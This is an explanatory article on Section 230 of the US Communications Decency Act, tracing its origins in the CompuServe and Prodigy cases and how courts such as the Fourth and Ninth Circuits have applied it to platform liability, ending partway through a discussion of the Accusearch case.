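# Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act and its effect on the regulation of social media and AI platforms

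## What Section 230 says and why Congress passed it

Section 230 is a short provision of US federal law that stops most lawsuits seeking to hold an online service responsible for what its users post. If someone posts a false and damaging claim about a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the writer but will almost always lose against Facebook. Congress passed the provision in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act, which was itself part of a much larger telecommunications law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), Congress has amended Section 230 only twice since, in 1998 and 2018. Many lawyers call it an "immunity," but courts dispute that word, so "Section 230 protection" is a safer name.

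The provision makes little sense without some older law about newspapers and bookshops, and two lawsuits over electronic bulletin boards.

### Newspapers, bookshops and bulletin boards

US defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a reputation, holds people responsible for passing on others' words according to how much control they have over those words. A newspaper that prints a reader's letter has publisher liability, meaning it is responsible for the letter much as if its own staff had written it, because an editor picked the letter and could have checked it. A bookshop that stocks a libelous biography has distributor liability, meaning the owner is responsible only after learning, or having reason to know, what the book contains.

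The lighter rule for bookshops is based on the Constitution. In *The CompuServe Case* (1992), Mike Godwin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, explained that a bookseller who was liable for every book would have to read every book, and so would sell fewer of them. Godwin traced the idea to *Smith v. California*, a Supreme Court case about obscenity.

Around 1990 it was unclear which of the two an online service resembled. CompuServe sold its subscribers access to thousands of information sources and more than 150 discussion forums. An independent contractor managed one of these, the Journalism Forum, and another company supplied it with Rumorville, a daily newsletter of broadcasting gossip. In April 1990 Rumorville allegedly called a rival database, Skuttlebut, a "new start-up scam," and Skuttlebut's developers sued both CompuServe and the newsletter's publisher.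 The facts set out by the Southern District of New York in *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991) strongly favored CompuServe, which had no chance to see an issue before it went up and took no share of the newsletter's fees. The judge compared CompuServe to a library, bookshop or newsstand. It was therefore liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the statements, according to a summary of the ruling by the Internet Library, a collection of internet-law decisions. The plaintiffs had no evidence that it did, and they lost without a trial.

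Prodigy, CompuServe's competitor, marketed itself as a family-oriented service. It had content guidelines, software that scanned every post for offensive language, and contractors called Board Leaders who could delete a message and send its author a ready-made explanation. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its "Money Talk" board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage, of "major criminal fraud" over a share offering. Stratton sued for $200 million. Prodigy argued that its users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to review by hand. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of the Supreme Court of New York, a trial court, held that Prodigy was a publisher. Ain agreed with *Cubby* that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookshops, but he found that Prodigy had exposed itself to greater liability by making a "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial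 control."

Suppose the same libel appears on two services. The first doesn't review any posts, so it is treated like a bookshop and isn't liable until it has reason to know about the libel. The second scans for swearing but misses the libel. Because it scans, it is treated like a newspaper and is liable for 60,000 messages a day that no employee has read. The cheapest way for the second service to reduce its risk is to stop scanning.

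Ain anticipated this objection and rejected it. He reasoned that if families wanted a cleaner service, the market would compensate Prodigy for the extra legal exposure. The argument had some basis, since Prodigy charged for its service and used its family-friendliness to attract customers. But Prodigy had about two million subscribers, so the lawsuit sought damages equal to roughly $100 per subscriber over a handful of posts.

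The rule was also less settled than later accounts often suggest. *Cubby* came from a single federal trial court and, as Godwin noted at the time, did not bind courts elsewhere. Neither did *Stratton Oakmont*, which was also one trial judge's decision. MediaLawLetter (1995), a newsletter for media lawyers, reported that Ain's ruling still left a trial to decide whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had been careless. The parties settled within months, before that trial took place. According to the press-freedom group RCFP, Prodigy said it was sorry if the posts had caused any injury, though its lawyers insisted that this was no apology, and Stratton agreed not to oppose Prodigy's effort to have the ruling overturned. Being liable for everything because it moderated was therefore a worst case for a company, but its lawyers still had to plan for it, and by then Congress had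 taken notice.

### The Cox-Wyden amendment

Congress was already arguing about online pornography. Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, wanted to make it a crime to post "indecent" material where anyone under 18 could see it, and he lobbied colleagues on the Senate floor with a "blue book" of pictures printed from the web. In June 1995 the Senate adopted his proposal by 84 votes to 16. Christopher Cox, a California Republican in the House, thought it was a bad idea and wrote an alternative with Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. Cox recalled in *Section 230* (2022) that about half of the senators who voted for Exon's measure had no internet connection. Cox is not a neutral witness, but a report from the time supports his account of the alternative's purpose. A week after the Senate vote, the Los Angeles Times (1995) described a plan to give parents blocking technology in place of federal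 regulation.

The House debated the Cox-Wyden amendment on August 4, 1995. No member rose to oppose it, so Wyden took the ten minutes reserved for opponents. In the Congressional Record (1995), Cox describes the CompuServe and Prodigy cases and concludes, "that is backward." He said the amendment was meant to protect "computer Good Samaritans," meaning services that screen offensive material for their customers, from the kind of liability that Prodigy had faced. It was also meant to establish a national policy that the federal government does not regulate content on the internet, because Cox did not want a "Federal Computer Commission."

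Representative Bob Goodlatte of Virginia argued that no company could take responsibility for editing everything on a bulletin board, which took in thousands of pages a day, far more than a newspaper. Representative Zoe Lofgren of California compared Exon's approach to blaming the mailman for what is inside a plain brown envelope. The amendment passed 420 to 4.

Those speeches contain two different justifications. The first, the Good Samaritan argument, is that services should screen more and existing law was punishing them for it. The second is that nobody can screen everything, so the law shouldn't require it. Both support protecting a company like Prodigy, which tried to screen and missed something. Only the second supports protecting a service that doesn't try at all, and the drafters did not make the main protection conditional on any screening.

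House and Senate negotiators included both Exon's criminal ban and the Cox-Wyden text in the final act. They changed "an information content provider" in the House version to "another information content provider," making clear that the law does not protect a service from liability for its own words. They also added a sentence barring claims under inconsistent state laws. The final statute omitted a clause denying the Federal Communications Commission any power over the internet. In 1997, the Supreme Court struck down the core of the indecency rules as unconstitutional in *Reno v. ACLU*, but Section 230, which was written as the alternative to those rules, remained in force.

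### The text and its two roles

The central sentence, subsection (c)(1), is 26 words long. It bars courts from treating any "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider." The word "user" extends the protection to an individual who passes on someone else's message. The sentence contains no test of knowledge, effort or good faith.

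Congress used the word "publisher" in Section 230 and did not mention distributors, so the text alone does not settle whether a service that knows about a libel and leaves it up can be liable, as a bookshop would be. Federal appeals courts have mostly ruled for the services since 1997. Brookings' *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230* argues that the statute is "deeply ambiguous" despite its simple language, and attributes this to both careless drafting and the early rulings.

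Subsection (c)(2) protects services and users from liability for voluntarily restricting access, in good faith, to material they consider obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable," even if the Constitution protects that material. Services have broad discretion because the standard is what they themselves consider objectionable. A companion clause protects those who give others the tools to restrict such material, such as the makers of filtering software. Courts have also applied (c)(1) to removal decisions, so a company that takes down a post often doesn't need (c)(2).

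Subsection (c)(1) depends on the difference between two roles the statute defines. An interactive computer service is any service or system that gives multiple users access to a computer server. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts have placed Google, Facebook, Amazon and Craigslist in this category, along with broadband providers, web hosts, and even libraries and employers that offer computer access. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information online. This includes the person who writes a post, and it can include a company.

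A company can be both an information content provider and an interactive computer service on the same page. When a newspaper puts a reporter's article on its website, it is the information content provider for the article, and anyone the article defames can sue the newspaper under ordinary defamation law. For the readers' comments below the article, the newspaper is only an interactive computer service, and (c)(1) protects it. If an editor prints one of those comments as a letter in the next day's paper, the old rule applies and the newspaper is liable as a publisher. A court therefore has to ask who created or developed the content at issue. The phrase "in part" makes this harder to answer, since a service can contribute to a user's post without writing it.

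### How a lawsuit runs

A US civil lawsuit begins with a complaint, which states the facts and the legal rule that the defendant allegedly broke. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case because the law gives no remedy even if all the alleged facts are true. If the judge refuses, discovery begins, and each side must hand over internal documents and make its people available for questioning under oath. Discovery can take years and cost more than the claim is worth. After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because no important fact is in dispute (this is how CompuServe won). Any remaining claims go to trial, often before a jury, and the loser can normally appeal only after the final judgment.

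Section 230 helps a service most at the motion to dismiss, because a judge can often see from the complaint alone that the plaintiff is suing over someone else's words. If the judge denies the motion, the service may be unable to appeal right away. Meta tried to do so after failing to get some claims dismissed in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 supplies "a defense to liability, not immunity from suit," and that Meta therefore had no right to appeal before a final judgment. The Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had reached the same conclusion in 2016. Unless it gets permission for an early appeal, a company that should have won its motion may have to go through discovery and a trial before a higher court can correct the mistake,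 so it may well prefer to settle.

### What the First Amendment protects without Section 230

Many of the effects that people credit to Section 230, or blame on it, come from the First Amendment, which would still apply if Congress repealed the statute. The First Amendment restrains the government, including courts that award damages for speech. It does not restrain private companies, so a user whose post Facebook deletes has no First Amendment claim against Facebook. It also makes most offensive speech lawful, and a plaintiff has no grounds to sue over a post unless it involves an unlawful act. ITIF (2021), a technology-policy think tank, points out that most objections to harmful political speech on social media, including hate speech and disinformation, have more to do with the First Amendment than with Section 230.

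The statute makes a difference for unlawful speech, such as defamation. Without it, the reasoning of *Smith* and *Cubby* would probably still protect a service that did not know what a user had posted, but it would give much less protection to a service that received a complaint and left the post up. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the constitutional protection is likely narrower than the statutory one. A constitutional defense would probably also take longer to resolve, because a judge can seldom determine before discovery what a company knew and when.

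### The belief that platforms must be neutral

Many people, some members of Congress among them, believe that Section 230 protects neutral "platforms" and that a company which starts choosing what to allow becomes a "publisher" and forfeits the protection. The statute has no such rule. Mike Masnick wrote Techdirt's *Hello! You've Been Referred Here Because You're Wrong About Section 230* (2020) largely to stop having to repeat this to people one at a time. As he explains, a website needs no certification and cannot "lose" its protection as a whole, because courts look at the specific content in dispute and ask who created it. (Masnick goes a little far in adding that a website "cannot be sued" over other people's content. Anyone can file a complaint, and the statute has exceptions, for federal criminal law and intellectual property among others.)

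Section 230 does not require platforms to be politically neutral. A forum for one party's supporters can delete every post that praises the other party and keep its protection for the posts it leaves up. The contrary belief has some basis in the text. The congressional findings at the start of Section 230 praise the internet as a forum for "a true diversity of political discourse," and (c)(2) requires good faith. But the findings impose no duty on anyone, and the good-faith condition applies to removing material and doesn't affect whether (c)(1) covers the posts that stay up. The idea that editing makes a service the publisher of everything on it is Justice Ain's rule from *Stratton Oakmont*, which Cox told the House was backward.

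## Which legal claims the statute blocks, and its exceptions

Courts apply Section 230 to each claim in a lawsuit separately, so a company can get some claims dismissed and still have to defend others. Most courts use a three-part test, according to Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Crowell & Moring. The protection applies if the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of content, and someone else supplied that content. The Ninth Circuit's standard wording of the test comes from its decision in *Barnes v. Yahoo, Inc.* (2009), a case about fake profiles that Yahoo failed to remove.

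Companies seldom have trouble with the first part, and AOL, Yahoo and Meta all met it without dispute in the cases below. The third part is harder to meet because a service fails it by helping to create the unlawful material. The Ninth Circuit decided that Roommates.com had done this by making users answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation. The second part largely determines which kinds of claim the statute blocks, and it depends on what it means to treat a company as a publisher.

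The defendant has to raise Section 230 and show that it applies. As first issued, the *Barnes* opinion also barred companies from doing this in a motion to dismiss. The court withdrew that passage after the consumer group Public Citizen and other organizations asked it to.

### Zeran v. AOL and liability after a complaint

On April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on an AOL bulletin board for "Naughty Oklahoma T-Shirts" with tasteless slogans about the attack. Buyers were to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. Zeran couldn't change the number because he ran his business from it. He called AOL the same day, and an employee assured him that AOL would remove the post but said it would not publish a retraction. More advertisements appeared over the next few days, and by April 30 he was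 getting an abusive call about every two minutes. Then a radio announcer in Oklahoma City read the first advertisement on air and urged listeners to call.

Zeran sued AOL for removing the post too slowly, refusing to print a retraction and failing to screen for repeats. He did not sue the poster, whom he said he could not identify because AOL kept poor records. Section 230 had become law by the time he filed, so he argued that Congress had abolished only publisher liability. He compared AOL to a bookshop and said his phone calls had given it the knowledge that makes a bookshop liable.

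In *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.* (1997), the first federal appeals decision on the statute, the Fourth Circuit ruled for AOL. Chief Judge Wilkinson reasoned that, in defamation law, everyone who helps pass on a false statement publishes it, including a bookseller. A distributor is a publisher held to a more lenient standard, so distributor liability is "merely a subset, or a species, of publisher liability," and the statute's bar on publisher liability covers it too. Wilkinson added that a service that receives a complaint has to decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the post, which is a publisher's job.

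He also thought that liability after a complaint would work badly in practice:

- Someone at the service would have to investigate each complaint, judge whether the post was defamatory and decide quickly what to do, for any of millions of posts.
- The service would risk liability only by leaving a post up, so it would tend to delete whatever people complained about, true or false. Anyone who disliked a post could take advantage of this at no cost.
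- A service that screened its own boards would learn about more bad posts and so expose itself to more lawsuits, which was the problem Prodigy had faced.

Wilkinson offered no evidence for these predictions about how services respond to complaints. Zeran's case also illustrated them poorly, because AOL could recognize a cruel hoax without delicate legal judgment, and its employee had agreed on the first day that the post should be removed. The argument is about the other complaints a service would receive if complaints like Zeran's could make it liable. Other judges found that argument persuasive. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in June 1998, and many federal courts have followed it (Hudson, 2009, *Zeran v. America Online, Inc. (4th Cir.)*).

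### Did Congress leave distributor liability in place?

Critics soon attacked the ruling. *Zeran v. AOL* (1998), an article published in the Journal of Internet Law within four months, argued that the Fourth Circuit was wrong. The best-known criticism came from Justice Clarence Thomas in October 2020, when the Supreme Court refused to hear *Malwarebytes, Inc. v. Enigma Software Grp. USA, LLC*, a dispute between two makers of security software. In a statement that binds no court, Thomas (2020) agreed with the refusal but urged the Court to reconsider the scope of Section 230 in a suitable case.

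Thomas conceded that some legal authorities call distributors "secondary publishers," but he gave three reasons to think Congress didn't mean to protect distributors. The same 1996 act makes it a crime to knowingly show obscene material to children, even if someone else created it, and he found it odd that Congress would impose liability based on knowledge in one section and silently abolish it in another. *Stratton Oakmont*, the ruling Congress was reacting to, had used "publisher" and "distributor" as separate terms. And in (c)(2) Congress wrote that no provider "shall be held liable." It could have repeated those words in (c)(1) if it had wanted to end all liability for other people's content.

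The first of these arguments is the weakest. Section 230 expressly exempts federal criminal law, so the two provisions can coexist even if *Zeran* was right. Thomas points out that people can also enforce the obscenity provision in civil suits, so the argument keeps some force. The third shows that (c)(1) is not a complete immunity, but the judges in *Barnes* accepted that and still wouldn't let Barnes sue Yahoo as a distributor. The argument from *Stratton Oakmont* is better, since legislators who set out to overturn a ruling might be expected to use its vocabulary.

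Defenders of *Zeran* have several replies. In 2021 the Texas Supreme Court answered Thomas with the Fourth Circuit's point that distributor liability is in some ways a subset of publisher liability. Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain wrote in *Barnes* that the statute doesn't mention defamation, so its bar on treating a service as a publisher applies to the law in general, and distinctions within defamation law don't matter. The blogger and law professor Eric Goldman, in *Justice Thomas Writes a Misguided Anti-Section 230 Statement*, objected that Thomas had taken a position before any party had briefed the question. Congress has also amended Section 230 twice since *Zeran* without changing (c)(1), although its silence is weak evidence of approval.

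The text alone probably doesn't settle what "publisher" means, since a lawyer in 1996 could have read it either way. Judges tend to choose a reading based on how they expect services to respond. Wilkinson expected services to delete material en masse. Judge Ryan Nelson of the Ninth Circuit, who agrees with Thomas, wrote in 2024 that a company that profits from unlawful content has a reason to practice "willful blindness" if knowing about the content doesn't make it liable. He still applied the existing precedent, as lower-court judges must.

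### Why people can sue over a broken promise

In late 2004 Cecilia Barnes broke up with her boyfriend, who then put up Yahoo profiles in her name with nude photographs, her work phone number and an invitation to sex. He also posed as her in chat rooms and sent men to the profiles. Strangers began calling her office and turning up there. Barnes followed Yahoo's policy and mailed in a copy of her photo ID with a signed statement asking for the profiles' removal. She wrote three more times over the next two months and got no answer. The day before a local news program was due to report on the case, Yahoo's director of communications phoned Barnes and said she would "personally walk the statements over" to the staff responsible, who would take care of it. Barnes relied on this and took no further action. The profiles were still up about two months later, so she sued, and they disappeared soon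 afterwards.

The Ninth Circuit treated the lawsuit as two claims about the same failure to remove the profiles. It blocked the claim of negligent undertaking, which holds people liable for physical harm when they take on a protective task and do it carelessly. It allowed the claim of promissory estoppel, under which a court can enforce a clear promise that someone reasonably relied on, even if that person gave nothing in return.

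O'Scannlain explained that a plaintiff can't escape Section 230 by renaming the claim. A judge has to ask whether the duty the company allegedly broke comes from its conduct as a publisher. For negligent undertaking it does, because Yahoo had taken on the task of removing content, which is something publishers do. He supported this with a 1952 California case in which someone had written a woman's phone number and an insulting description of her on the wall of a bar's bathroom. Her husband told the bartender, who said he would remove it when he got around to it. The California court held that a jury could find the bar's owner liable for republishing the insult by leaving it there.

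Yahoo's duty would come from its promise, which showed that it meant to be bound, just as if it had promised to deliver a desk. What Yahoo promised "happens to be removal of material from publication," but making that promise is a separate act from removing the material. O'Scannlain admitted that promissory estoppel lies on a "sometimes blurry boundary between contract and tort" (tort is the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence).

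The result is slightly perverse, because Yahoo ignored Barnes for months at no legal risk and became exposed when an employee tried to help. The court answered that a company can protect itself by stating that it doesn't intend to be bound, and that neither a general monitoring policy nor an attempt to help is enough to create a contract. Barnes's claim survived another motion to dismiss in December 2009. The law firm Proskauer's *Barnes v. Yahoo Opinion on Remand* (2009) described the case in its subtitle as a lesson for website operators not to let employees make promises they can't keep. Zeran had received a similar assurance from AOL, but his lawyers pleaded negligence.

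### The duty to monitor

*Barnes* did not settle when the statute blocks claims based on duties that come from neither a promise nor defamation law. Nearly any rule imposed on a website affects its users' content, so the Ninth Circuit has had to decide how much a duty can affect that content before the statute blocks the claim.

In a 2016 case, a woman sued the company that owned Model Mayhem, a networking site for models. Two rapists had been using the site to find victims, and she alleged that the company knew this and failed to warn her. The judges let the claim proceed because the company could have posted a warning without removing or monitoring user content.

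Airbnb and HomeAway tried to use that reasoning against Santa Monica, which had restricted short-term rentals. The city's 2017 ordinance required rental platforms to collect taxes, disclose booking data, refuse to complete bookings for unregistered properties, and charge no fees for related services, according to Midpage's *HomeAway.com, Inc. v. City of Santa Monica*. The platforms argued that they would in practice have to monitor and remove listings. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica* (2019). The judges asked whether a duty would "necessarily require an internet company to monitor third-party content," and found that this one would not, because a platform could comply by checking a property's registration when someone tried to book it and didn't have to review what hosts had written.

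In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit set out a general test for deciding which claims Section 230 blocks. Christopher Calise had bought a car-engine kit through a Facebook advertisement and never received it, and Anastasia Groschen had bought a toy that looked nothing like the picture. They alleged that Meta courted advertisers in China although it knew that nearly 30 percent of those advertisers' ads broke its own rules. Meta argued that Section 230 should block any claim stemming from its publication of other people's content. The court disagreed and told judges to ask two questions about the duty behind each claim. The first is where the duty comes from. If it comes from something other than publishing, such as a contract or the company's role as a product designer, Section 230 doesn't apply. The second is what the duty would require the company to do. If the company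 would have to monitor third-party content or face liability, Section 230 blocks the claim.

The plaintiffs' claims for negligence, unfair competition and unjust enrichment (keeping money that should in fairness be returned) failed, because Meta could have avoided liability only by vetting advertisements. Their two contract claims survived. Meta's terms of service said it would combat harmful conduct, and the judges sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether this was a binding promise.

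The test's second question, taken alone, would block the contract claims too, because Meta can't keep a promise to combat scam advertisements without looking at advertisements. Nelson avoided this result by stopping once he found that the duty came from a contract. The Model Mayhem case has a similar problem, since, as Nelson remarked, a company can't warn users about a danger without considering it. In *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*, Goldman complained that it was unclear where the duty questions fit into the three-part test. He also argued that Santa Monica's ordinance plainly did require monitoring, because a platform that doesn't check its listings will advertise rooms nobody can book. That seems right about how the business works, but the judges were asking only what the ordinance compelled.

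The test is still the law in the Ninth Circuit, which restated it in *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc.* (2025) and again in August 2026, when the court refused to hear Meta's early appeal.

### One post and four claims

Suppose a user of a neighborhood app falsely writes that a local dentist reuses needles. The dentist reports the post, and an employee replies by email that the company will delete it by Friday. Relying on this, she drops her plan to seek a court order against the user. The post stays up for two months, and patients leave. She can still sue the user, as Techdirt's *Why Section 230 Matters And How Not To Break The Internet* (2020) emphasizes. If she also sues the company in a federal court in California, her claims would probably go like this:

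| Claim | The dentist's argument | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | The company spread a false statement about her. | Blocked. The user supplied the statement, and under *Zeran* her report makes no difference. |
| Negligence | The company carelessly left the post up after she reported it. | Blocked. Removing posts is a publisher's job, whatever name she gives the claim. |
| Broken promise | An employee promised deletion by Friday, and she relied on that. | Not blocked, but she must still prove a clear promise and her losses. |
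| Product defect | The company built an app that lets people post anonymously and has a poor reporting tool. | Probably blocked, because the harm comes from what the user wrote. |

Whether a plaintiff can sue over a broken promise could depend on whether she files in federal or state court. California's state courts have repeatedly applied Section 230 to contract claims, according to Goldman's *When It Comes to Section 230, the Ninth Circuit is a Chaos Agent*, so they might block a claim that a federal court would allow.

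The design claim is the least certain. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that Snapchat's design encouraged dangerous driving, because the duty to design a safe product differs from a publisher's duties. But in 2024 the same court rejected negligent-design claims against YOLO, an anonymous messaging app. The dentist's case looks more like the YOLO case, because the app's design would not have harmed her without the false post.

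### The exceptions

Subsection (e) names the kinds of law that Section 230 doesn't affect. In its August 2026 opinion the Ninth Circuit listed four areas:

- **Federal criminal law.** Federal prosecutors can charge a service with a crime as they could charge anyone else.
- **Intellectual property.** A copyright or trademark owner can sue a service over what its users upload. Courts have disagreed about rights that exist only under state law, such as a person's right to control the commercial use of their own face.
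- **Communications privacy.** Federal and state laws against intercepting private messages still apply.
- **Sex trafficking.** Victims can bring federal civil claims, and states can prosecute. Congress added this exception in 2018 through a law known as FOSTA.

An exception only removes the defense. The plaintiff or prosecutor still has to prove that the service broke the law in question.

Apart from sex trafficking, Section 230 has no exception for state criminal law, so a state prosecutor generally can't charge a service as the publisher of a user's post. It also has no general exception for federal civil law. In 2008, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Chicago, held that Section 230 protected Craigslist from a claim under the Fair Housing Act, a federal civil-rights law. States may enforce any law that is consistent with Section 230, but it preempts, or overrides,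 state laws that are inconsistent with it. Section 230 may also block suits that ask a judge to order a company to do something other than pay money. The Ninth Circuit suggested that Congress barred any "cause of action," as well as any "liability," in order to include such suits.

### What (c)(2) adds

Barnes also argued from the heading of subsection (c), "Protection for good samaritan blocking and screening," that Congress couldn't have meant to give a service that does nothing the same protection as one that tries to screen content. O'Scannlain said this argument had more force than her others, but replied that services that screen get additional protection from (c)(2).

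One benefit of (c)(2) is that it covers services that (c)(1) doesn't. A housing site that writes a discriminatory questionnaire and requires users to answer it has no (c)(1) protection for those answers, because it helped create them. If the site deletes a profile it considers obscene and the user sues, it can still rely on (c)(2).

The other benefit, protection for taking posts down, adds little in practice, because O'Scannlain also wrote that (c)(1) covers every decision "whether to edit, to remove, or to post" other people's content. (c)(1) is also easier to use than (c)(2), since the company's good faith doesn't matter. Thomas objected to this too, writing that broad readings of (c)(1) had "eviscerated the narrower liability shield" in (c)(2), as quoted in Law Street Media's *SCOTUS Rejects Malwarebytes Certiorari, Justice Thomas Invites Section 230 Case*.

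The clause protecting makers of filtering tools overlaps less with the rest of Section 230, and it was the clause at issue in *Malwarebytes*. Malwarebytes sold security software that blocked its customers from using the products of a competitor, Enigma. Enigma sued, and the trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. Justia's *Justice Clarence Thomas Details the Potential Dangers of Granting Sweeping Immunity* (2020) reports that the Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the protection "does not extend to anticompetitive conduct." TechFreedom, a think tank, had asked the Supreme Court to take the case because it believed the judges had added a good-faith requirement to a clause that doesn't contain one (*Justice Thomas Garbles Section 230 in Unwarranted Judicial Commentary*). Goldman similarly complained that a plaintiff can now get around the clause by alleging an anticompetitive motive.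 A security company that blocks a rival's program may therefore have to defend its reasons in court, even if the program is harmful.

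## When a platform counts as an author of the content

A service has no Section 230 protection for a post if the service was responsible, even "in part," for the post's "creation or development." A user and a service can therefore both be responsible for the same post.

"Development" is harder to define than "creation," since whoever writes a post clearly creates it. A site that sorts posts into categories or makes them searchable has developed them in some sense, but if that were enough, hardly any site would have protection. If "development" meant only writing the words, it would add nothing to "creation," and judges try not to read a statute in a way that makes a word redundant. Judges have been looking for a meaning between these two readings for more than 20 years.

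### A fake dating profile

In October 1999 someone using a computer in Berlin created a profile of the actress Christianne Carafano on Matchmaker.com, a dating site. Members had to complete a questionnaire with more than fifty multiple-choice questions and up to eighteen essay questions. The impostor picked "looking for a one-night stand" from a menu, wrote that Carafano wanted a "hard and dominant" man, and gave her home address. Carafano received a fax threatening her and her son, and they stayed away from home for months.

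In *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com, Inc.* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the company behind the dating site Matchmaker from a suit over a false profile of Carafano. The trial judge had ruled against Carafano on other grounds, but thought Section 230 did not apply because Matchmaker had supplied part of the profile. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that no profile "has any content until a user actively creates it." Carafano objected that Matchmaker asked 62 detailed questions and wrote the menu of answers, whereas eBay, which had won a similar case, only sorted its users' feedback into positive, negative and neutral. The judges called this a difference of degree. They wrote that a service has full protection "so long as a third party willingly provides the essential published content."

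Under that reasoning, a company could ask its users for almost anything without being responsible for their answers. Five years later, the same court considered a questionnaire that was itself allegedly illegal.

### What Roommates.com asked its users

Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one, and had about 150,000 active listings. Before users could search or post, they had to use drop-down menus to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, and to give their preferences in a roommate on the same three points. Someone looking for a room could choose to live with "Straight or gay" men, only "Straight" men, only "Gay" men or "No males." Two fair-housing groups sued under the federal Fair Housing Act and California law, which restrict such questions and statements in the housing market.

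An eleven-judge "en banc" panel of the Ninth Circuit, which can overrule the court's usual three-judge panels, heard the appeal in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). Chief Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for the majority, examined the site feature by feature.

The company had written the questions, so it was plainly the information content provider for those. The answers were harder to classify because users had chosen them, but Kozinski held that the company had helped develop them by offering a short list of answers and refusing to serve anyone who didn't pick one. He compared the company to a real estate broker who says, "Tell me whether you're Jewish or you can find yourself another broker." The search and email systems also lost protection because they used the answers to decide which listings people saw, so that a gay man, for example, would get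 no email about a room whose owner had ruled out gay men.

The last page of Roommates.com's registration process had a blank "Additional Comments" box where users could describe themselves and the roommate they wanted. Some wrote that they were "NOT looking for black muslims," or that the applicant "MUST be a BLACK GAY MALE." The site published these comments as written, and Judge Kozinski held that Section 230 protected it from liability for them.

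Roommates.com asked for both kinds of content and displayed both, but only the menus required users to supply exactly the information that the plaintiffs said was illegal to demand. A user could fill the blank comment box with complaints about dirty dishes, and the company gave no hint that it wanted anything discriminatory. The result did not depend on offensiveness, since the comments were far uglier than a menu choice about children, or on who profited, since only paying subscribers could read the comments.

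Kozinski turned this contrast into the material-contribution test. A website "develops" content, and loses its protection, only if it contributes materially to what is allegedly unlawful about that content. Improving or rearranging the content in other ways doesn't count. He gave some examples:

- An editor who corrects a user's spelling or trims a message for length is still protected if the message turns out to be libelous. An editor who deletes the word "not" from "[Name] did not steal the artwork" is not, because the deletion creates the libel.
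- A dating site can make its users state their race and religion from a menu, because it is legal to choose a date on those grounds.
- An editor who publishes a message that he doesn't believe the sender meant for publication is responsible for putting it online, even if he changes nothing.

Kozinski said that *Carafano* was correctly decided but too broadly worded. Matchmaker's menu supplied some of the suggestive words in the profile, but the profile was libelous because it was false about Carafano, and only the impostor was responsible for that falsehood.

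He also told judges to decide close cases in favor of the website. Otherwise, he wrote, sites would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites" from lawyers arguing that some feature had tacitly encouraged a user to break the law.

### Does the test assume that the content is illegal?

Judge Margaret McKeown, joined by two colleagues, would have protected the answers and the search system as well. She used a definition of "development" from Webster's dictionary, "gradual advance or growth through progressive changes." Kozinski cited another definition from the same page, "making usable or available," and added Wikipedia's definition of web content development. McKeown pointed out that the Wikipedia definition includes organizing and editing, which courts had long treated as protected. These definitions don't resolve much here, and Kozinski didn't take his actual test from either source.

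Her main objection was that the test is circular. Protection against liability matters only when a company might otherwise be liable, yet under Kozinski's test a judge has to consider whether content is unlawful before deciding whether the company is protected. A menu asking for a user's city works exactly like one asking for a user's sex. She argued that the majority treated only the second as "development" because it had already made up its mind about housing discrimination.

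Kozinski replied that a judge doesn't have to find anything illegal. The judge can assume the plaintiff's claim is right and ask who would be responsible for the illegality. That makes the test workable, but the later ruling in the case supports part of McKeown's complaint. In 2012, after almost four more years of litigation, the Ninth Circuit decided in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com, LLC* that the housing laws don't apply to people's choice of whom to share their home with. This meant that Roommates.com had lost its protection for contributing to illegality when its questions had been legal all along.

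McKeown also noticed a gap in the test. A statement isn't legally defamatory until someone communicates it to other people, so a website that merely displays a libel arguably contributes to its unlawfulness. Kozinski clearly didn't intend this, since he protected the comment box, but his wording allows that reading.

### Paying for confidential phone records

The next important case came from the Tenth Circuit. From 2003 to 2006 a company called Accusearch advertised on its website, Abika.com, that it could get details of the calls made from any phone number. Customers paid Accusearch, which hired outside researchers to get the records and delivered the results. Federal law forbids phone companies to disclose such records without the subscriber's consent, so the researchers almost inevitably had to use fraud or theft. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, sued and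 won an order requiring Accusearch to give up $199,692.71 in profits.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc.* (2009), Accusearch argued that the information in the telephone records came from other people, since it had neither made the calls nor compiled the records. Judge Harris Hartz traced "develop" to an Old French word meaning to unwrap. A photographer develops a picture by bringing out an image already on the film, and in that sense Accusearch had developed the records by exposing them to view.

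This meaning is so broad that it could cover any website, so Hartz used the word "responsible" to narrow it. We wouldn't ordinarily call the builder of a highway responsible for a bank robber's escape along it. He concluded that a service is responsible only if it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive about the content." AOL had won an earlier case over incorrect stock prices from an outside supplier, and Hartz distinguished it because AOL hadn't asked for the errors. Accusearch had asked for confidential records, and selling them was unlawful because they were confidential.

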